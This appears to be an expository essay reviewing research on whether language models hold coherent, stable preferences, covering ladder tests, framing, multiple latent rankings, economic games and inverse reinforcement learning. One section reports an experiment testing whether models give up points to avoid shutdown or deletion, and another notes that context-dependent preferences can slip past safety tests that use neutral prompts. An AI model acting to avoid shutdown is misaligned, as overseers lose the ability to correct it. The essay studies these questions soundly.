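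They then compared every step with 30 unrelated events, 20 times each at a temperature of zero, showing each pair in both orders equally often. A ladder passed against a given event if the model never chose a higher step less often than the step below it. Ladders passed 59.5% of the time on average across the 16 models and settings, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%.

The models chose the better of two steps 97% of the time when they compared them directly, so confusion about the steps can't explain the failures. The choices weren't random either, since a step's position on its ladder helped predict held-out choices for 95% of ladders. The failures were worst for ladders about personal freedom and religion and least common for those about life and species.

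But the pass rate is a poor measure of a model's overall coherence. A model passes if it chooses the unrelated event at every step. This can be sensible, because a slightly better kayak shouldn't outweigh an end to poverty, but it means that a model can score well without responding to the ladder at all. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, and its choices also changed the least from step to step. A version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pretrained had the lowest pass rate. The researchers calculated its win rates from exact probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. Repeated answers at a temperature of zero would hide most such dips.

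Ajayi and colleagues found that larger models didn't consistently pass more often. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60.0%. This doesn't directly contradict *Utility Engineering*, whose smallest models had half a billion parameters and may have struggled with the task itself. Coherence could improve until models are competent at the task and then level off. Developers also often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so a small model may have inherited some of its coherence.

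Reasoning made a clearer difference.

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models, most in the GPT-5.4 family. Some of that gain may come from flatter choices. With reasoning, all three GPT-5.4 models showed a statistically clear upward trend on fewer of their ladders.

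These results don't necessarily contradict the growing position bias in the portfolio experiment, because the two studies measured different things. Ajayi and colleagues combined both orders before scoring a ladder, so they could have missed a stronger pull towards one position. Reasoning may make a model's averaged choices more orderly while making any single answer depend more on position. The studies also used different models, so neither shows what reasoning does in general.

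### Would a model give up points to avoid being shut down?

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) looks for coherent preferences about what happens to the model itself. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. In most versions, choosing 3 also brought something the model might dislike, such as less computing power, shutdown or deletion, at an intensity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 brought free time. A player who cares about shutdown but also wants points should choose 3 when the intensity is low and switch to another number at some higher level.

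The researchers tested 48 combinations of model and consequence, running each version 50 times at each intensity. Intensity had a statistically significant effect on the choices in 23 combinations, and in 15 the model switched its majority choice within the range. The researchers judged 26 combinations (54.2%) to show no trade-off at all and only a handful to be coherent. The paper's figures for the coherent combinations differ, with 8.3% in the introduction and five cases (10.4%) in the abstract.

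Coherence here means a particular pattern of switching, which a chooser with a stable ranking might not show. The prompt told the model that its goal was to get as many points as possible. A model that always chooses 3 is following that instruction, and may also rank points above every consequence offered. A person who didn't care about losing computing power would also always choose 3. A model that never chooses 3 when the intensity is above zero may be equally consistent.

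At the control intensity of zero, nothing bad would happen, so a model that still avoided 3 was probably reacting to a word such as "deletion" and ignoring what the prompt said about it. The stronger evidence against stable preferences is that 45.8% of the combinations had unstable transitions. A model that takes the points at intensity 4, declines them at 5 and takes them again at 6 has no single threshold at which it starts giving up points to avoid the consequence.

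### Why the studies disagree

The results range from cycles in fewer than 1% of triples to coherent trade-offs in only about a tenth of cases, but much of this gap disappears when we compare similar tests. When models chose directly between a better and a worse version of the same thing, they chose the better one in every comparison in the portfolio experiment and 97% of the time in the ladder experiment.

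How coherent a model appears depends at least as much on the standard of coherence as on the model. To pass a ladder test, a model has to get six steps right. If each step were independent and went right 92% of the time, the model would pass about 60% of the time, which is close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found. The same answers would therefore be 92% coherent when scored by step and 60% coherent when scored by ladder. The steps probably aren't independent, so 92% is only a rough guide, but it is within the range of the transitivity scores for portfolios.

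The options also differ. The 500 events in *Utility Engineering* vary greatly in how good they are, and the portfolios differ only in two numbers given in the prompt. Questions about religion and personal freedom have no such numbers, and people disagree about these topics in the text that models learn from. The ladder study had its lowest pass rates on them. A model can therefore have an orderly ranking of investments and a disorderly one of religious freedoms, as a person might.

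*Utility Engineering*, the portfolio experiment and the ladder experiment all averaged over the order of the options. Mikaelson and colleagues did not correct for order in their game, since 3 was always the option with the most points. If a model tended to answer "2" or "3" out of habit, that would be part of its measured preference.

Ajayi and colleagues write that a coherent chooser would pass nearly 100% of the ladder tests, but they compared models only with one another, so we don't know how often people would pass. People in Abdel Haq and colleagues' study often changed their choice when they saw the same pair of life stories again, so many people would probably also fail a test on religion that requires six consistent steps in a row. A pass rate of 60% is therefore good evidence against a perfectly ordered ranking, but weak evidence that a model's preferences are less stable than a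 person's.

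## Could a model hold several rankings instead of one or none?

Most models in the ladder tests reversed their choices too often to have one perfectly ordered ranking, but the choices were too regular to be random. A model that holds several rankings could produce both results if context or chance determines which ranking guides each answer. Its answers could then contradict one another even though each ranking is consistent.

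### How consistent rankings combine into a cycle

Suppose a town council has three members and can afford only one of a library, a park or a swimming pool. Ann ranks them library, park, pool. Ben ranks them park, pool, library. Cleo ranks them pool, library, park. Ann and Cleo outvote Ben and put the library above the park. Ann and Ben put the park above the pool. Ben and Cleo put the pool above the library. The council's votes form a cycle, although each member's ranking is consistent. The philosopher Ramon Llull described this problem in his thirteenth-century writing on church elections, and economists now call it the voting paradox.

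A fourth imaginary chooser, the Committee, holds all three of the council's rankings and picks one at random before each answer. It chooses the library over the park, the park over the pool, and the pool over the library, each 67% of the time. A researcher who looks only at the more common answer to each question would conclude that the Committee has no ranking, although a ranking guided every answer.

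In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young propose that language models resemble the Committee. Models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and further training combines the judgments of many raters. The researchers call the result a "parliament of thoughts". They claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings, and say nothing about their internal mechanism.

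### Can one ranking plus noise explain the choices?

Chawla, Thompson and Young tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to choose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more residents, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each model received every pair in both orders and in four versions of the prompt, with random letters as labels.

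The test relies on a property called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. If one ranking plus noise produces the answers, the model must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The score gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so the same amount of noise overturns it less often. The Committee fails this test because it picks the library over the pool only 33% of the time, when it should do so at least 67% of the time.

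Because repeated answers vary by chance, even a chooser with one ranking would show some shortfalls. The researchers simulated how large these would be, and the real shortfalls were significantly larger for nearly every model and task. The excess remained when they analysed one prompt version and one answer order at a time, so it didn't come from mixing different prompts. The excess ranged from almost nothing, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to about 9 percentage points, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

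This result rules out less than it seems to, because the test assumes that noise affects every item equally. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a ranking that gives each event its own variance, and such a ranking can fail the test. Suppose a chooser has one ranking, in which A, B and C have mean values of 1, 0.5 and 0, but is unsure about C. The variance is 0.05 for A and B and 3.95 for C. Then A beats B 94% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, but A beats C only 69% of the time, 25 points less often than it beats B.

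Unequal noise of this sort can't produce a true cycle, because the item with the higher mean still wins more than half the time. True cycles are therefore better evidence. The researchers give an example from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Even a true cycle doesn't require several rankings. A shopper comparing phones that cost $300, $320 and $340, each slightly better than the last, might ignore a $20 difference and take the better phone, but refuse to pay $40 more. She would then prefer the $320 phone to the $300 one, the $340 phone to the $320 one, and the $300 phone to the $340 one. She follows a single rule and has no ranking of the three phones. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons on several dimensions can cause cycles, as can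 noise that affects several items together, but they test only the explanation based on combined rankings.

### How many rankings does each model have?

To count the rankings, the researchers fitted a mixture model with up to five of them. For each answer, it first draws a ranking k with a fixed probability, then picks item i over item j with probability

P = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)

Here θ_ik is the score of item i in ranking k, and σ again converts a score gap into a probability. α_k is the share of answers that are coin flips. The researchers included it because models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, and may say they are picking at random.

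The count weights each ranking by how often the model uses it. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. An asterisk in the table marks a fit that didn't settle reliably.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
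| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

The counts near 5 are the least trustworthy, because five was the maximum and the method recovered five rankings poorly from simulated data. For Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, the method found only one ranking (a count of 1.00), even though the model failed the transitivity test by about 3 percentage points more than chance would produce. Either the method missed a mixture of rankings or something else caused the failure.

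Many people's answers to the car dilemmas gave a count of 2.57. The most common human ranking, with a weight of 59%, protects children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, protects doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the most common human one, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3's rankings resemble neither human ranking. One of Gemma 3's rankings spares a pregnant woman but sacrifices a child in a stroller.

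A mixture of five rankings has 254 adjustable numbers for 50 items, compared with 49 for a single ranking, so it will fit the data better even if it is wrong. To check for this, Chawla and colleagues repeatedly hid a fifth of the pairs and predicted the answers. The mixture did as well as the single rankings or better in most cases. The gains were largest on the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and cities. The researchers attribute the small gains to the models having roughly one ranking on those two tasks. By their own counts, however, five of the seven models have several rankings of jokes, and four have several of cities.

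Another weakness is that the method never observes a complete ranking. Ann's ballot would show the order of all three projects, but the mixture model uses only the percentage of wins in each pair. Those percentages come from separate prompts, so there is no way to know whether any two answers reflect the same ranking. A researcher could instead ask for all the comparisons in one conversation and repeat the conversation many times. If a model drew one ranking per conversation, the same few complete rankings would recur.

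### Cycles on questions with a right answer

Comparing the populations of two cities doesn't require a preference, because there is one correct ranking. Yet by this method, DeepSeek-R1 14B has about three rankings of cities. Denver, the 19th largest US city, is third in two of them, which have a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the one with the largest weight. Triples that include Denver failed the transitivity test 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%.

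A language model that is unsure of Denver's size could produce this pattern. It would sometimes treat Denver as one of the largest cities on the list and sometimes as one of the smallest, while its estimates for the other cities stayed the same. Fitting the mixture model would produce several rankings, but a better description would be that the language model has one ranking and is unsure where Denver belongs in it.

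Chawla and colleagues accept that having several rankings on the factual tasks reflects confusion, but they interpret having several on the car dilemmas and jokes as a sign of plural values. This distinction rests only on the subject of the questions, as nothing in the fitted rankings marks it. If confusion can produce several rankings of cities, it can also produce several rankings of pedestrians. Gemma 3's choice to spare the pregnant woman and sacrifice the child looks more like confusion than a moral outlook.

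The factual tasks can still serve as a baseline. Four of the seven models have clearly more rankings on the car dilemmas than on cities, which mildly supports the idea that poor knowledge isn't the only cause of multiple rankings. OLMo 3 7B has about half as many on the dilemmas as on cities, and Qwen 2.5 14B has slightly fewer. Better support would come from the models' written reasoning, which the researchers suggest examining. If the answers that fit the status-protecting ranking came with arguments about how useful doctors are, and the others with arguments about protecting the weak, we would have a reason to call the rankings two sets of values.

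### The same question inside a different task

In the mixture model, chance determines which ranking a model uses. If context determines it, a model should answer consistently within one setting and differently in another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the deployment context, the task a model is doing when it makes the choice. Five models chose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and in a neutral condition where they saw only the question. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering A or B, but the main patterns also held when they answered immediately.

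The models made more than 1.2 million choices in total, about half of which compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were subjective, such as a country's "vibes" or how cool its people are. The other two were life expectancy and how democratic a country is.

For each model and trait, the researchers compared every pair of contexts, 300 comparisons in all. The two contexts produced significantly different choices in 37% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The researchers also reran the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with reworded prompts and with different temperatures. For that model, rewording caused a significant shift in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%), and changing the context in 22 of 60 (37%). So context mattered more than rewording, though 30 comparisons on one model are too few to show by how much.

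A difference between contexts doesn't by itself indicate a difference in values, because answers to factual questions shift too. Life expectancy in Japan doesn't depend on whether someone is writing a school essay or a Reddit post, but 31% of the comparisons on the two factual traits showed a significant shift, compared with 40% on the subjective ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive model, the factual traits shifted more often, in 14 of 20 comparisons, compared with 19 of 40 for the subjective traits. Most of the factual shifts were small, though. The gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries moved by 0.4 positions on the factual traits and by 1.9 on the subjective ones.

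The direction of the shifts is better evidence that context has a systematic effect. All five models favoured countries of the Global South more than usual in the video script, and countries of the Global North more than usual in the neutral condition. Five models from three countries would be unlikely to shift in the same directions by chance.

### Lives, money and the neutral prompt

The other choices used 50 outcomes based on the *Utility Engineering* list, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and an AI avoiding shutdown. The researchers fitted a separate ranking for each context. The broad order barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Outcomes such as nuclear war stayed where they were. Closer comparisons changed more, and 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

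The strength of preferences changed more than their order. To measure strength, Trhlik and colleagues fixed the value of "no change" at zero and divided the value of one outcome by that of another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. Between two contexts, the ratio typically differed by a smaller factor, about 1.55.

The highest and lowest of five noisy estimates will differ even if nothing real has changed, and the researchers ran their paraphrase check only on the country questions. So we can't tell how much of the 2.47 would have come from rewording alone. Some of the shifts are still striking. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. It did so in two regions in the video script and in none in the other three contexts. A safety test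 that used only the neutral prompt would have missed this.

The neutral prompt's results differed from those of the other settings more than any other setting's did, except Reddit's. Models given no task wrote in a formal, essay-like style and hedged more than in any other context. This undermines the idea that a bare question reveals what a model prefers before context affects the answer.

It is much less clear that the preferences changed. A journalist and a video blogger might pick different countries as "cool" to suit their audiences, and a freelancer writing for both audiences would do the same without any change in taste. Trhlik and colleagues concede that they can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in what it infers about users' expectations. The same problem applies to the film recommendations.

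### Is a model fair, or does it recognise the game?

Researchers can change the setting of an economic experiment while keeping the payoffs the same. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used the dictator game in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. In this game, one player offers another a share of a pot of money and keeps everything if the other rejects the offer, so a purely selfish player offers nothing. Most of the ten open-weight models they tested offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot, but Google's Gemma 3 always offered nothing.

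The role assigned in the prompt changed some models' offers a lot and others' very little. These are average offers as a share of the pot, calculated from the researchers' regression estimates.

| Model | Advising the player | Playing, addressed as "you" | Playing a character called Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
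| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 4 Scout's selfish answers in one role and fair answers in the other don't necessarily show that it has two rankings. An adviser's job is to serve the client, and even a generous person could tell a client that the rules let them keep everything. Mistral Small 3.1's results are harder to explain this way. Its offer rose from 16% to 44% when the prompt stopped saying "you" and asked it to play Player A, although the model was a player in both cases.

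To measure fairness, the researchers used a standard formula for the value of offering a share p:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the money the player keeps. The other terms are penalties, weighted by α when the player keeps more than half and by β when the player keeps less. Below an even split, raising the offer by one percentage point costs the player one point of money and removes 2α points of penalty. So apart from random variation, a player with an α above 0.5 offers an even split, and a player with an α below 0.5 keeps everything. The estimates of α were between about 1.5 and 3.7 for every model except Llama 4 Maverick, at about 0.2, and Gemma 3, whose answers varied too little to estimate it. The paper's figures for people are about 0.42 for α and 0.49 for β.

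*LLM economicus?* (2024) had estimated the same two penalties from the ultimatum game, where a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing. The penalty for getting more than the other player (guilt) was larger in models than in people, but the penalty for getting less (envy) was smaller. Cook and colleagues found that both penalties were larger in most models than in people. They also admit that the formula can fit almost any behaviour in the dictator game, so a good fit is weak evidence that a stable concern for fairness produced the offers.

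The researchers then hid the game inside other stories. In one, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full price. The payoffs match the dictator game's, but offers moved towards zero as the stories became more anonymous and technical. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions.

One explanation is that the models care about fairness between people but not between a trader and an institution. People also give less to strangers who seem more distant, so a single ranking that depends on who receives the money could explain the choices in both stories. Another explanation is that the models recognised a famous experiment and repeated what they had read about it. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%. Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game,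 but in the dictator game the player loses nothing if the other one refuses. After reading the models' reasoning, Cook and colleagues concluded that the new stories worked at least partly by steering models away from this academic knowledge. If so, the even splits may have come from imperfectly recalled academic knowledge and be weak evidence that the models care about fairness.

Asking the models to play fictional people with different jobs and backgrounds changed their offers less than changing the story did. These personas explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but at most about 6% in the other models. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant named Kathleen, still offered 45% and justified it by citing an accountant's professional values.

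### When does a ranking for each context explain anything?

The claim that a model has a different ranking in each context explains its unstable choices only if it predicts choices that nobody has yet observed. If every rewording counts as a new context, the claim fits any set of answers, even the Echo's, and merely renames the instability.

A model can hold a separate ranking for each context only if its choices within each context are orderly. Cook and colleagues' job-search experiment shows how this can fail. The models decided whether to take a job at a given wage or keep collecting unemployment benefits while they waited for a better offer. From the lowest wage that a model accepted, Cook and colleagues estimated its patience, from 0 for caring only about today to 1 for caring about the future just as much. For most models, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 as the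 wages and benefits changed within a single version of the prompt. Giving these models a separate level of patience for each story can't explain variation within one story. Presenting the problem as a job search instead of a trade in a financial asset also affected models differently, raising the estimate for Mistral Small 3.1 by 0.46 and lowering it for Phi 4 by 0.38.

In an earlier study of the dictator game, Ma (2024) found that how closely models resembled people depended on the model and the prompt in a way that "does not follow a clear pattern". In Trhlik and colleagues' study, by contrast, all five models shifted in the same direction on the video scripts. A separate ranking for each context is therefore more plausible for countries than for patience.

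Even if a model's choices were orderly within each context, that would not show that it holds several rankings. The five rankings of outcomes correlate at 0.96, so we could equally describe them as one ranking whose close calls depend on the audience. Testing new contexts could help decide between these descriptions. If a model holds a few separate rankings, then writing a podcast or a legal brief should produce one of the rankings already observed. If it has one adjustable ranking, new contexts should produce intermediate orders, with a slightly different one for each audience. Trhlik and colleagues expect other writing tasks to fall near or between the ones they tested. If most fall between, the number of rankings will depend mainly on how many contexts a researcher tries.

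## Can choices alone tell a preference from a bias?

Every ranking in the studies so far depends on a decision about how to interpret choices. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, Buchanan and Foster assumed a formula for how models weigh risk, and Chawla, Thompson and Young treated some answers as coin flips. Different decisions would have produced different rankings from the same answers. A mathematical result about people shows that we can't work out from the choices alone which decision is correct.

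### One behaviour, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. It models a chooser as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the chooser wants it. The planner turns those numbers into behaviour, and contains all the chooser's good sense, biases and mistakes. The resulting policy π specifies what the chooser does in every situation. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if p(R) = π.

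Suppose a chooser picks the certain program when the disease problem uses the word "saved" and the gamble when it uses the word "die". At least four explanations could account for these choices.

| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational chooser | 1 for the certain program in the "saved" version and for the gamble in the "die" version, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the highest reward |
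| Anti-rational chooser | The same numbers with a minus sign | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Fixed rule | 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and follows the rule "certain if 'saved', gamble if 'die'" |
| Flincher | More for certainty in both versions | Takes the highest reward, except that the word "die" distorts the comparison |

The fixed rule is the no-preference reading, and the imaginary Echo is an example of it. The Flincher is the heuristics reading.

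Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward. A planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy is enough to prove this. They also show that reversing both the planner and the sign of the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, so every explanation has a counterpart in which the chooser wants the opposite. The Flincher's counterpart loves gambles and tends to pick what it likes least.

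More observations wouldn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Other ambiguities in this field are milder. For example, nobody can tell from behaviour whether a reward runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, but the order of the options is the same either way.

The ambiguity matters to anyone who acts on the inferred reward. If an AI assistant tries to serve a person without knowing which explanation of their choices is right, it can't rule out serving them badly. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits those choices makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

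### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation.

No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the policy. The fixed rule is hardly any longer, since it consists of the policy and a reward of zero. The rational chooser consists of the policy, an instruction to give 1 point to whatever the policy does, and a short loop that picks the action with the most points. The anti-rational chooser adds a couple of minus signs. All three are therefore close to the minimum length.

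A believable account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, including details such as why arbitrary numbers seem to affect the prices people offer for chocolate more than the prices they offer for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the policy doesn't contain this information, because people from different cultures disagree about which choices are mistakes, and even one person's view can change over time.

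They present this last step as a conjecture. Their measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the believable account is one character long. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't be used to choose between the Flincher and its twin, because their programs differ only by minus signs.

In practice, researchers know only some of a model's answers and have to predict the rest. A ranking with a shortcut might predict the answer to a new question well, but a list of past answers can't predict it at all. This is a good reason to test a fitted ranking on held-out choices, although an orderly fixed rule would also pass the test, as the Echo could with Mazeika and colleagues' events.

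### What extra assumptions add

To tell a preference from a bias, researchers also need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, or beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People make such assumptions all the time. When someone takes an umbrella on a rainy day, we assume that they want to stay dry, not that they want to get wet and are bad at achieving it.

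The most common assumption is noisy rationality, under which a chooser takes an option more often the more it values it, as in the softmax formula. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much this assumption adds. It first considers a learner known only to have an average loss, compared with acting optimally, that shrinks towards zero. The learner's choices reveal its favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing about how it values the others. If the learner is also noisily rational, researchers can bound the error in their estimate of its whole reward function, and the bound depends on how often the learner visits each situation. Similarly, if a diner always orders the soup, we can't tell how she ranks the other dishes, but if she is noisily rational and orders the fish twice a month and the steak once a year, we can infer that she prefers the fish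 to the steak.

Noisy rationality fails for choosers with systematic biases because it assumes every departure from the best option is random. Researchers can instead build specific biases into the model of how an agent plans. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) did this for false beliefs and for a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and estimated preferences, beliefs and biases together from an agent's movements around a simple grid. Several sets of preferences often fit the same few movements.

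This approach covers only the biases that the researchers thought of. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any simple model of human choice will be wrong in some respect. They work out how far real behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward becomes misleading. For language models, we can similarly ask how wrong an assumption about order or wording has to be before it changes the ranking.

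### Splitting a choice into preference and order

Suppose a model picks option A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. In log-odds, the score gaps that softmax turns into probabilities, these figures are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. Let v be the model's preference for A and m the premium that an option gets for coming first. Then

v + m = 1.39

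v − m = −0.41

Adding the equations gives v = 0.49, and subtracting them gives m = 0.90. Without the order premium, the model would pick A about 62% of the time.

Two equations with two unknowns nearly always have a solution, whatever the model is doing, so finding one doesn't mean we have measured something about the model. Other assumptions fit the same two percentages equally well.

| Assumption about order | Share choosing A without the order effect |
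|---|---|
| Coming first adds the same premium to either option | 62% |
| In 40% of trials the model takes whatever comes first, and otherwise it follows its preference | 67% |
| Order distorts the answer only when A comes first | 40% |
| The model has no preference, and a rule produces both percentages | No such share exists |

These assumptions even imply different answers about which option the model prefers. Asking the same two questions a million times wouldn't help, because it would only make the 80% and 40% estimates more precise. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of choice identifiable if unlimited data from it would be enough to recover its reward function, or an equivalent one. The equations with v and m meet this definition because they have only one solution, but the definition assumes that the equations are correct, which is what's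 in doubt here.

New formats can put them in doubt. Suppose a researcher replaces the labels and asks again.

| Format | A when first | A when second | Preference v | Order premium m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 80% | 40% | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| New labels, steady preference | 70% | 54% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| New labels, no steady preference | 55% | 25% | −0.45 | 0.65 |

In the second row, the order premium is less than half as large, but the preference is almost unchanged. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, so it is evidence for a preference that the labels don't affect. With k formats, a researcher has 2k percentages and k + 1 unknowns, one preference and a premium for each format. That leaves k − 1 chances for the assumption to fail, so a single format can't test it, while five formats give four chances.

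Comparing formats takes many answers. With 50 independent answers in each order, the estimate of 0.49 has a 95% range from about 0.04 to 0.94, so a second format would have to differ greatly for the difference to be detectable. With 1,000 answers in each order, the range is 0.39 to 0.59. Even then, some assumptions are hard to tell apart. If the model picks whichever option comes first in some trials, its estimated preference is 67% in the first row and 64% in the second, nearly as steady as the 62% from the equations.

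The Echo can still pass, as it could in Huang's study, if the words describing A and B stay the same. The researcher therefore has to reword the options too, and wording is harder to correct for than order. A bias toward the first option helps A in one order as much as it hurts A in the other, but the effects of "saved" and "die" have no such symmetry.

The Flincher's score gap is 1 under gain wording and −1.2 under loss wording, for an average of −0.1. With that average gap, it would pick the certain program 48% of the time, so it looks nearly indifferent. By construction, though, its real preference is a gap of 1, and only the loss wording distorts it. To recover that number, a researcher has to assume that gain wording is neutral. Averaging over many wordings is therefore a less promising way to find a hidden ranking than it first seemed, unless the distortions cancel.

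### Choice with frames

Economists can describe such choices without estimating the size of any distortion. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, define a frame as observable information, such as a default option, that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice. In their theory, the chooser picks an option for each pair (A, f), where A is a set of options and f is a frame. They work out when a single ranking can summarize choices across all frames, meaning that an option is at the top of a set exactly when the chooser picks it in at least one frame.

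In the original disease problem, the Flincher usually picks the certain program in one frame and the gamble in the other, so the ranking places neither above the other. If the certain program saves 400 people, the Flincher usually picks it in both frames, and the ranking places it above the gamble. The ranking contains only the preferences that no frame overturns, much like the ones Paleka calls strong.

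In the example with 80% and 40%, this ranking leaves A and B undecided, because each is the more common choice in one order. The figure of 0.49 depends on assuming an equal premium in both orders. Without that assumption, the close cases remain undecided, and testing more frames can only increase their number.

Someone also has to decide which information is irrelevant. Answer order is clearly irrelevant. The "75% lean" label is harder to classify because it can be a real hint, and a request for a film recommendation isn't a frame. These judgments are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and we can't infer them from the choices alone.

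Salant and Rubinstein also say that even when a ranking describes the choices, it is still worth studying how frames affect those choices. The Flincher and the Echo may have the same ranking for a given list of frames and still react differently to a new frame.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated both at once. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each played games with a scripted partner, and the prompt disclosed the partner's rule. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and both players received 10 tokens per round.

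In the public goods game, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but more than one to the two players combined. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their contributions fall below a threshold. In the common-pool dilemma, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Each game also has an environmental score that doesn't affect either player's earnings.

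Preferences and errors are hard to separate here. Suppose a token contributed to the public good returns 0.4 to the player and 0.8 to a partner who always copies the player's last move. A player who contributes loses 0.6 now but gains 0.8 in the next round, when the partner copies the contribution. A selfish player who thinks ahead will contribute, and so will a generous player who doesn't. Their choices differ only in the last round, when a selfish player has no reason to give.

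Abels and colleagues describe what a model values by

U = θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a·Y] − θ_eq·|X − Y| + θ_env·E

up to a fixed scale. X is the model's money, Y the partner's money and E the environmental score. θ_m is the weight on money, and θ_a is the share of that weight that goes to the partner. θ_eq and θ_env are the weights on equality and the environment. Five further numbers describe imperfect decisions: how closely choices follow the values, how much the model discounts later rounds, how often it plans only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it answers at random.

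Some of this model's normative assumptions are easy to spot. Choices can follow the values closely or loosely but never run against them, which excludes the anti-rational twin. The weights on money, equality and the environment must add up to 1 (ignoring the sign of the equality weight), because otherwise doubling them all and halving the precision of the choices would give the same behaviour. The starting assumptions also favour careful planning, so the method infers errors only when the choices require it.

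To compare the games with simpler tests, the researchers gave the models 15 sets of one-off choices, mostly standard tests from economics and psychology, such as splitting money with another person. With no instructions about what to value, all three models gave the partner's money about the same weight as their own in these tests. In all three games, they gave it a weight close to zero. They also gave the environment less weight in the games than in the tests.

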